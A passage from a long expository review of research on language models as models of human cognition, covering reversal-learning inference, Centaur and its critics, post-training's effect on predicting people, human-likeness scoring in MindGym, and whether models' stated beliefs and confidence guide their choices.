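*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* used these odds and swapped them after 50 rounds. When the models made their own choices without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B adapted more like a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner than Centaur did, although Centaur better predicted that learner's choices. Newer models can also adapt slowly, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did without reasoning in Wang and colleagues' changing task.

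Fast switching, however, doesn't show that a player understands reversals. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with a learning rate near 1 also drops an option after one loss, because its estimate of the option's value depends almost entirely on the latest outcome. To distinguish such a learner from a player that understands reversals, an experimenter can reverse several rules at once and see whether a player that discovers one change also adjusts choices it hasn't yet had a chance to relearn.

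### One mistake, four changed rules

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a reversal task with four invented words. For example, the correct responses might be "left" for *baf* and *zir* and "right" for *teq* and *dru*. A correct response earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. Each block lasts 15 to 32 trials, after which all four correct responses reverse without warning. They later reverse back, and a session has 10 to 16 blocks.

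Suppose the first word after a reversal is *baf*. The player answers "left" and gets no reward. If *teq* comes next, a player who relearns each word separately will answer "right", which was correct before the reversal. A player who infers that all the rules have reversed will answer "left". The answer to the first different word after the initial mistake therefore distinguishes the two ways of learning.

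The participants were people recruited online, 11 open-weight base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four proprietary models: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. The open-weight models answered without reasoning. Zeng and Wang do not specify whether the first three proprietary models could reason before answering.

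A session counted as "inference present" if accuracy on the critical test was significantly above 50%. In those sessions, both people and models got the first trial after a reversal wrong almost every time. On the next new word, people were right more than 90% of the time and models about 80%. In the other sessions, the models recovered gradually, as expected if they were relearning the words one at a time.

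The accuracy figures are high partly because of how the sessions were classified. To be placed in the "inference present" group, a session had to pass a statistical test. A session with ten blocks has nine reversals and needs at least eight correct answers out of nine to pass, while a session with 15 reversals needs at least 12 out of 15. Every session in the group therefore has an accuracy of roughly 80% or more.

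The share of sessions that qualified is more informative. It was 16.2% for the open-weight models, while guessing would produce at most 5%. The share rose with model size and was higher among the proprietary models, but people qualified significantly more often than the models overall. Across all their sessions, the open-weight models were right on 45% of critical tests. A player who relearned every word separately would get nearly all of these tests wrong, so one mistake often seems to have weakened the old rules for the other words too.

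The selection of participants probably exaggerates the human advantage. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 people because their overall accuracy was below 80%. A player who relearns each word makes about four mistakes in an average block of 23 or 24 trials, which is an accuracy of about 83%, so a few more slips would lead to exclusion. A player who infers the reversal makes only one mistake per block and could slip far more often without being excluded. The models only had to perform above chance just before each reversal, which is a much easier check.

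The open-weight models also had help that people did not. After each answer, the researchers added the correct response and its reward to the history, even if the model had chosen wrongly. A model that answered "left" for *baf* would next see "baf right $25" instead of its own answer. The models' choices therefore had no effect on what they saw next, although Zeng and Wang call this a closed loop. Because the two sets of rules kept alternating, a model could also find earlier places in the text where *baf* went with "right" and copy the responses to the other words from there. This would be useful inference, but it wouldn't require the general idea that everything has reversed.

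### What differed inside the models

Zeng and Wang then looked at the open-weight models' activations just before each answer. They trained a simple classifier on the activations for two of the words to tell which set of rules was in force, then tested it on the other two words. It was right 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% in sessions without, where chance was 50%. In the last third of the layers, the figures were 92% and 81%. The models' representation of the rules was therefore less tied to particular words when inference was present. The words themselves could be identified about 99% of the time in both kinds of session.

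Zeng and Wang also measured whether changing the rules shifted the activations in the same direction for every word. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average was 0.50 with inference and 0.41 without. They compare this arrangement to one that other researchers found in the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, when people made similar inferences.

Model size could explain part of the difference, because larger models made the inference more often and tended to represent the rules more clearly. But size can't explain why, within sessions where inference was present, the arrangement was also weaker on the trials a model got wrong.

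Two kinds of further training provide stronger evidence:

| | Sessions with inference | Correct on the critical test |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 16.2% | 45% |
| Trained to predict task sequences | 76.1% | 77% |
| Trained only to arrange their activations | 43.2% | 63% |

The first kind of training used new words and left out the trial straight after each reversal. It made the models' representations of the rules more consistent across words, although it didn't target this directly. The second kind rewarded only parallel shifts in the activations, not correct responses. It improved accuracy on the critical test by 21 percentage points when applied to the later layers. When applied to the early layers, it improved accuracy by only about 5 points, which was not significant.

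These results suggest that the arrangement helps cause the inference. However, the second kind of training used labels showing which set of rules applied on each trial, which a player normally has to work out. The models may have improved because they learned from the labels to track the rules, whether or not the shifts were parallel. Training another group with the same labels but without requiring parallel shifts would help separate the two explanations.

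## How closely do language models' choices match people's?

Da Pelo and colleagues got good predictions of human choices from models that could look up the payoffs in advance. Their result is one example of a wider problem. Researchers who call a model human-like may mean quite different things. Some mean that it gives a high probability to the choices people made, others that its average behaviour is close to the human average, and others that it plays a whole game as a person would. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

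### Predicting a choice and making one

Predictions under replay are again usually scored by the average negative logarithm of the probabilities given to the person's choices, so lower is better. A choice given a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, one given 0.5 scores 0.69, and one given 0.1 scores 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

No model can reach a score of 0 if people are partly unpredictable. If someone picks the left machine 70% of the time, in no predictable pattern, the best possible average score is 0.61. Psychologists call this limit the *noise ceiling*.

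A model can also score well without any information about the task. Suppose a player repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A program that ignores the rewards and always gives an 80% probability to a repeat will score 0.50, much better than tossing a coin. If the same program plays the game itself, it will start with a random machine, stay for about five rounds, and then switch regardless of the rewards, so it will earn no more than a random player. It predicts the player well because the player's last choice already reflects what they have learned.

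### A profile of 35 models

In 2024, *CogBench* had 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2, make their own choices in seven experiments. These included the urn, horizon and two-step tasks, as well as a game in which each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst it. The models, all now obsolete, answered without extended reasoning and at temperature 0 in the main tests.

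The researchers computed ten measures of behaviour, such as the weight on the prior, the learning rate and the willingness to take risks. On each measure, a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached human-level performance in five of the six tasks that measured it. But none of the seven best-known models was human-like on most of the ten measures. Almost all of those seven beat people at the horizon task while exploring very little. In the balloon game, models either never took a risk or always risked everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but got the same score.

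Larger models generally performed better and planned more in the two-step task. The amount of training text made no substantial difference. However, the sizes of some proprietary models are uncertain because their developers have not published them.

*CogBench* also reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer, makes models more human-like. The profiles of models with this training were on average 11.7% closer to the human profile than those of models without it. Model size could account for part of the difference, because the group without human feedback included several small variants of Llama 2.

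### Centaur

Another approach is to train a language model on human choices. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) recorded the final activations of LLaMA 65B, a base model, as it read each problem, and fitted a linear formula to predict people's choices from them. Over 67,200 choices in the horizon task, LLaMA's own predictions scored 0.69 (lower is better), about the same as tossing a coin. The formula scored 0.39, and a cognitive model designed for the task scored 0.43. In simulations, the formula's choices had an average regret of 2.38, close to the human 2.33 and far below LLaMA's 7.21, and showed the directed exploration that GPT-3 had lacked.

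In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to many tasks at once. They collected Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. Each record is a written transcript of one person's session, with their responses marked. To build their model, Centaur, they kept the original weights of Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and added a small set of adjustable numbers, equal to 0.15% of the model's parameters. They trained these numbers only to predict the marked responses.

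Centaur's training used 90% of the participants and left the rest for testing. Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that differed from anything in the training data. In every case, the score came from the probability of the person's response, with no written reasoning:

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
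| Two-step task with a magic-carpet story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

When predicting the choices of new people, Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. It typically gave the option a person chose a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur had a large advantage over the cognitive model in the three-option bandit, but that model had hardly transferred to the task. It scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 for guessing evenly among the options, so Llama is the more useful comparison.

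The logic questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which usually offers five options, and giving each of five options equal probability scores 1.61. If these questions also had five options, Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did but no better than chance.

Binz and colleagues consider it a much stronger test to let the model continue from its own choices. They call this "open-loop" simulation, though others call it closed-loop. In the horizon task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, compared with people's 52.8, and explored in a similar way. In the two-step task, some of its runs were purely model-free, some purely model-based and some a mixture, as with people. But Psych-101 included both tasks. Centaur has done worse on other tasks. Its runs were erratic in the reversal task from *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, and its results were near chance in Guiomar and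 colleagues' four-button game.

### Does Centaur use the task?

A person's earlier choices often predict the next one, so Centaur could score well by continuing patterns in those choices while ignoring the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by removing either the task or the earlier choices from the prompt. Centaur still beat specialised cognitive models when the prompt left out the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the prompt left out the earlier choices.

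Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made three changes to the prompts for four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. In one task, the person chooses which trees to plant in two gardens by pressing one button to accept a tree and another to reject it.

- When Liu and Ding removed the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
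- When they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J, it again beat the cognitive models on all four.
- When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding instructions. The first two tests are weak evidence for this. Most of the task is clear from a record of someone planting trees and earning points, even without instructions. In the second test, the prompt contains an instruction to press J, followed by the choices of a person who often presses something else. A system that predicts people's choices should disregard an instruction that the person is plainly not following.

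The third test is better evidence, because it shows that Centaur can beat a specialised model using the choices alone. That doesn't mean Centaur ignores the rest of the prompt when it is available, because its predictions were significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones.

Centaur's authors do not appear to have published a formal reply. Live Science asked them about the criticism for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had no response by publication. The article also quotes Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved in either study. He thought the criticism had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader programme.

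Later evidence counts against the claim that such models ignore the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 base models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. They then removed different parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured how much of the advantage over even guessing survived in eight of the models. The last column of the table shows what the averages would mean for a two-option task in which the full prompt scores 0.49 and a coin toss 0.69:

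| What the prompt contained | Advantage retained | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Choices and layout, with stimuli and feedback blanked out | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Choices and a minimal description of the options | −0.26 | 0.75 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found. But 75.7% of the total loss came from blanking out what people saw and what happened after each choice, for example by replacing a number of points with "some points". Choice history was informative in the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

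The models may have done worse partly because they had never seen such vague transcripts in training. A model that encounters "some points" for the first time may perform badly even if it made little use of the exact numbers before. The negative values suggest a problem like this, since a model that only lacked information could give each option equal probability and score zero.

Another of Oh and Gobet's tests avoids this problem by changing only the order of earlier trials. In one task, people pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets are unrelated, so their order is irrelevant, and shuffling them hardly affected the trained models' predictions. In another task, people choose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Each offer depends on the previous answer, and shuffling the trials did affect the predictions. The models had evidently learned more than a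 habit of continuing recent choices.

Oh and Gobet did not run these tests on Centaur itself, but their models are a reasonable substitute because several with 3 to 8 billion parameters matched a reproduction of Centaur on new people in familiar experiments. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, only three of the 14 trained models beat the best model without the extra training, although all 14 had beaten it on familiar experiments.

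A model could predict people's choices perfectly without explaining how they choose. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur specifies no mechanisms of cognition and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Oh and Gobet largely agree, and recommend using such models to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach given the randomness in people's choices. If a trained network predicts choices in a task much better than a psychological theory does, the theory has missed some structure in people's behaviour.

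### Assistants predict people less well

In May 2026, many of the same researchers released a much larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to compare base models from the Qwen, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The base models predicted people's responses better in almost every direct comparison.

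They report the differences as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Compared with their base models, models trained to follow instructions were worse by an average of 0.11, models trained to reason by 0.14, and models trained to handle images by 0.07. These effects are small. For comparison, the improvement from Llama to Centaur on new people had a d of 0.20.

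The result for reasoning models concerns their training, not extended reasoning. The researchers scored the probability of each response at its place in the transcript, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

Post-training may worsen models' scores by making them too confident, but this can't be the whole explanation in Psych-201, because the post-trained models also guessed people's choices correctly less often. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time. A base model that gives A a 70% probability scores 0.61 (lower is better), while an overconfident post-trained version that gives it 95% scores 0.93. Both rate A as the most likely choice, so they would guess correctly equally often.

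The largest differences were in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in the language experiments because they are models of human language, and that training for correct answers overwrites the mental shortcuts people use when reasoning.

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models got better at predicting people's choices over the same period, so the gap could have widened without the instruction-tuned models getting worse. The trend comes from one family of models, and other developers may train theirs differently.

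The prompt format doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers used plain transcripts, which might favour base models, but post-trained models did even worse with the chat format they were designed for. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, gave each kind of model its usual format and tested them on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation games. Base models still did better, by 9.7 to 1.

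Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by giving it a *persona*, a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues put an imaginary interview before each transcript, giving the real participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect sizes were negligible, ranging from d = −0.02 to 0.02. The personas did not help even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

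However, the transcript already contained the person's earlier choices, which may have made the persona redundant. A persona could be more useful when the model has no such record. The finding still casts doubt on whether a few personal details let a model predict a particular person's next choice.

Further training does not always cause this decline. Binz and colleagues, who developed Centaur, tested it on Psych-201 experiments that it had not been trained on and found that its predictions had improved by a d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. This finding is the closest they come to answering the shortcut criticism, though it shows that the training transfers to new tasks but not how.

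### Why *CogBench* found the opposite

The two findings about post-training conflict less than they seem, because they use different measures. *CogBench* compared each model's overall profile with the average person's, while Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts each of a particular person's responses.

Suppose half of all people always take a certain risk and the other half never do. A model that takes the risk half the time matches the human average, but it scores 0.69 at predicting individuals, where lower is better, which is the same as guessing at random. A model that sees a person's first few choices and predicts they will keep making the same choice scores close to 0. If this second model made its own choices, it might always take the risk, which would put it far from the human average.

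The two methods also require different skills. In *CogBench*, a model has to work out what to do from the instructions and then learn from its own results. Training as an assistant should help with that, and a base model that doesn't follow the instructions will choose differently from people simply because it isn't doing the task. In Psych-201, the model continues a transcript of a person already doing the task, and base models have learned to continue other kinds of text in the same way.

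The age of the models may matter too. *CogBench* used models from 2023 and earlier, and Psych-201 found only a very small gap in the older Qwen generations. No one seems to have run both measures on the same pairs of base and post-trained models. Doing so would show how much of the conflict comes from the measures and how much from the models.

*COGGYM* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a third measure. It compared the average answers of 50 models, run in their default configurations, with people's average answers in 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging how much blame someone deserves. Larger models came closer to people. Among open-weight models, release date made little consistent difference after accounting for size. In the written experiments, the best model explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers. By comparison, the average answers of one half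 of the human participants could explain 93% of the variation in the other half's, after a correction for sample size. These experiments involve single judgements, so they do not measure learning from rewards.

### A network that judges human-likeness

When a model makes its own choices, it may reach a point in the game that no participant reached, so there is no human record to compare it with. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues addressed this problem in MindGym, their collection of 25 interactive tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network on the records of more than 500 people. Given any history of play, the network estimates how likely a person would be to make each possible choice next. For people whose records were not used in training, the networks' predictions were right more often than random guesses by an average of 37.6 percentage points.

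The networks then judged GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash as they played with different kinds of memory. The paper's main text does not specify whether these models could reason at length before choosing. A model's score depends on how probable the network finds its choices, with 0 for random play and 1 for the average person. The table compares models that saw only the current situation with models that saw the full history. It also gives the KL divergence between the probabilities of the model and the network, where lower means closer:

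| | Score, no history | Score, full history | KL, no history | KL, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.833 | 1.005 | not available | not available |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.623 | 0.944 | 0.200 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.536 | 0.835 | 0.166 | 0.136 |

MindGym's likelihood scores reward predictability, so they can make a model look more human-like than it is. Taken alone, the scores suggest that memory makes the models much more human-like, and that GPT-5.6 Luna with a full history is as human-like as a person. But the network assigns probabilities to the model's choices, so a model can raise its score by always taking the likeliest one. In Psych-201, the model instead assigns probabilities to a person's choices, and overconfidence lowers its score. To see the effect in MindGym, suppose people choose A 70% of the time. A person's choices then have an average log probability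 of −0.61, while a model that always chooses A gets a better average of −0.36, even though its choices vary less than people's.

This happened in the *N-back* task, where the player sees a series of items and reports whether each one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Most items don't match. Without any history, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "non-match" 96.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 49.7% when matches and non-matches counted equally, which is no better than chance, but it still scored 1.101 for human-likeness. With the full history, its accuracy rose to 77.5% and its human-likeness score fell to 0.975.

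KL divergence avoids this flaw because it compares the model's whole set of probabilities with the network's. The full history reduced the divergence only modestly for DeepSeek and Qwen, and Qwen's reduction could be due to chance. Greater predictability accounted for 76% to 95% of the improvement in likelihood scores with three of the four kinds of memory. With the fourth, which retrieved the six most similar past events, the divergence from people increased.

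Cao and colleagues also compared closed-loop play with replay, using four tasks and the DeepSeek and Qwen models. During replay, the choice a model proposed differed from the recorded one 43% to 53% of the time, depending on its memory. In a version of the two-step task set in a castle, the second-stage options differed between replay and closed-loop play in two thirds of rounds. The best-scoring kind of memory changed between replay and closed-loop play in four of the eight combinations of task and model. A ranking based on replay may therefore not hold when the models' own choices take effect.

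The castle task also shows that a model can score well while behaving very unusually. GPT-5.6 Luna with a full history scored 1.249, well above the average person, but it chose the same first door as on the previous round in 95.8% of cases. In games that the human network generated by itself, the average repeat rate was 49.5%, and 95% of the simulated experiments fell between 39.0% and 62.6%.

The score doesn't capture this because the network predicts each choice from the model's own earlier choices. If a player has taken the same door ten times in a row, the network can reasonably predict an eleventh, as it would for an unusually persistent person. Each repeat may then look plausible, even though hardly anyone would play the whole game that way.

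## Do the beliefs a language model states guide its choices?

A model may choose as people do, or choose well, for reasons unconnected with the probabilities it gives when asked. In decision theory, a choice is the last link in a chain. The player observes something, forms a belief about what it can't observe, and takes the action that pays best on average given that belief. With a language model, the chain can break in three places:

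- The model may draw the wrong belief from the evidence.
- It may state a belief that differs from the information it is using.
- It may choose an action that its belief doesn't support, as low-effort models sometimes did in Guiomar and colleagues' button game.

A model can state the correct posterior and still not use it to make a choice. Researchers usually ask for the probability and the choice in separate prompts. When asked for a probability, a model can apply Bayes' rule to the mammogram problem and answer 9%. When asked what the doctor should do next, the same model might recommend a biopsy because articles about positive mammograms usually go on to discuss biopsies. The recommendation could be right, but the model would have reached it without using the 9%. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that ordinary question-answering tests can't detect whether a model uses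 its stated belief to choose, because the stated belief and the scored answer are the same output.

### A belief, a payoff table and the wrong action

Suppose a model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and the model earns these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

The model has watched the opponent for some rounds and states a 70% probability that it will play A next. The average payoffs are then

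A: 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.32

B: 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.21

If the model plays A, it gives up 1.89 points by its own estimate. But playing B doesn't prove that the model used the estimate, because any probability above 51% favours B, and a model that always plays B would make the same choice. Researchers therefore need many games to see whether the model's choices change when its beliefs do.

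### Beliefs in words and in activations

The payoffs above come from a prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, which tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on three kinds of game. In the first, the opponent plays A and B with fixed probabilities that the model has to infer. The second is a poker game with three players and 20 cards, where the model can't see the other players' cards. In the third, The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word, and the players give one-word clues while trying to work out who doesn't know it. The models had to reply with only their action, without reasoning first.

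The researchers measured the models' beliefs by asking the models to state them and by training linear probes to predict the hidden facts from the activations just before the model acted. The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method.

A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check this, the researchers trained equally simple formulas on the raw facts of the game. These formulas came close to the probes only when predicting how often the opponent played each action, so the model had evidently computed part of the answer to the harder questions. The probes still have an advantage in the comparison with stated beliefs, because they were trained on many games with the right answers supplied. The paper also defines an internal belief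 as the most accurate information a linear probe can extract, but the model may not use that information.

Early in a game, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than the stated beliefs did, as measured by the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. The coefficients for both then declined. The one for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the two-action games and by the third turn in the other two games.

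In the two-action games, this decline may matter less than it seems. In one prompt, the opponent plays A either 28% or 63% of the time. Each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the 63% type by 2.25, however late in the game it comes. After 20 rounds against a 63% opponent, those odds would typically be about 200 to 1, and another A should raise them to 450 to 1. That moves the probability only from 99.5% to 99.8%, so a model that ignored this late evidence would be less coherent but almost as accurate. This argument is much weaker for poker, where a player usually still has a lot to learn after three turns.

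### How much the models lost by ignoring their beliefs

In about 95% of the two-action games, the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. This figure overstates the problem, because the researchers scored the model's play using the probability it gave each action, so a model that gave the better action 99% would still have fallen short. The size of the loss is stronger evidence. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on its internal beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The models also failed to make full use of the beliefs they stated.

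Llama's preference for the letter A explains part of the loss. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its internal belief, but it gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was best. The preference stayed with the letter when the researchers changed the labels. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

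Models could also choose well without a clear belief. In one version, the opponent was one of two types that differed only in their payoffs. The larger models found the best response more often in this version than in two easier ones, although their activations revealed the least about the opponent's type. They may have chosen an action directly from the opponent's past moves.

The gap is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared with three.

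### Reasoning before a move

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS 20B move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They compared the moves it made after reasoning with those it made when forced to answer immediately. They used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The value lost by not making the best move under the estimated belief fell from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.27 with it.

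The improvement did not seem to come from a sharper belief. In situations left out of their training, the probes identified the model's current square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. However, activations at the end of the reasoning may mostly represent the chosen move instead of the current square. The estimated values are also unreliable, since they predicted only 29% of moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing.

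Two simpler findings don't depend on those values. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from another decision, its choice tended to follow that reasoning, so what it had written evidently influenced its moves.

### When a stated probability counts as used

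Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set out two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is the belief behind a choice. The first is that it contains everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. For a medical diagnosis, this means

P(ill | stated probability, decision) = P(ill | stated probability)

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If 30% of each group are ill, the diagnoses add no information to the stated probability. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability left out. The model passes this test if the illness rate is the same in both groups, even if that rate isn't 30%.

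The second condition is that choices move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Researchers can test both conditions without knowing how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues prove that, without knowing this, researchers can test nothing more from stated beliefs and decisions within a single task. A model that meets both conditions behaves like some near-rational agent that holds the stated belief, but it could still be misreporting what it believes.

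They applied the tests to data on heart disease and diabetes, and to two probability models built by a paediatrics expert, one for fever and one for crying. Each model gave a probability and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the patient or declined to. GPT-5 ran at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 always reasons at length, and Llama 4 Scout does not. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the first condition. The table shows the size of the failure, measured as the percentage by which knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting illness from the stated probability:

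| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

High effort roughly halved GPT-5's mismatch on heart disease but made little difference elsewhere, and the averages are too uncertain to show a general benefit. Small failures may also be a harmless result of rounding, since a model that states both 28% and 32% as 30% could still use the difference when it decides.

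The second condition held better. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. So the stated probabilities were incomplete but informative about what the models would do.

### Betting, searching and abstaining

Larger mismatches appear when a model has to act on its confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, then had them bet on those events at prediction-market odds. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three smaller open-weight models. Only the Gemini models can reason at length. In a practice bet on a fair coin, every model except Gemma 2 9B consistently chose the favourable side. On real events, no model bet on the side implied by its stated probability more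 than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

The models may have revised their estimates before betting, because the betting prompt included the market's probability and the earlier question did not. For example, a model might give an event a 60% probability and then be shown a market probability of 80%. Based on its first estimate, it should bet against the event. But if it treats the market's probability as evidence and raises its estimate to 85%, it should bet on the event, and the study would count that bet as inconsistent.

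In another test, which avoids this problem, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if unsure. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some models. Across all the experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent (an average correlation of 0.17), though seven models are too few to settle this.

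Models also seem to ignore the cost of being wrong. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%. A model that is 75% confident expects to lose 1.75 points by answering. Yet the models kept answering nearly all questions, even at a penalty of 100. These are results for four of the ten model versions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled by the penalty, and always abstaining would score 0:

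| | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the confidence | Model's score | Score if a program applied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Reasoning made DeepSeek less overconfident but no more likely to abstain, so its choices matched its confidence even less often. Telling models to use their confidence made almost no difference.

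### Evidence that confidence does matter

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model, none using extended reasoning. They measured each model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the probabilities of the answer tokens, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty. Confidence stated in words also helped to predict abstention in all four models.

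To test for a causal effect, researchers altered Gemma's activations along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. For this test, the researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the direction may have partly represented the choice to abstain. That would make the result less surprising.

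The two abstention studies are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues found that models abstain more on questions where they are less confident, while Wang and colleagues found that models don't raise their confidence threshold for answering when mistakes are penalised more heavily. Kumaran and colleagues also told models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", which is easier to follow than a penalty that the model has to convert into a threshold, as in Wang and colleagues' study.

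### Is the wording to blame?

Some of the mismatch may come from how researchers word their instructions. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to abstain when its confidence was below a stated level, but their original wording had little effect. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) makes the most detailed case that different answers can reflect one belief. Wilder also worked on the medical study by Yamin and colleagues. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They asked for a probability in some questions and a decision in others, and they worded the decisions in three equivalent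 ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability is above 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that wins four points or loses one.

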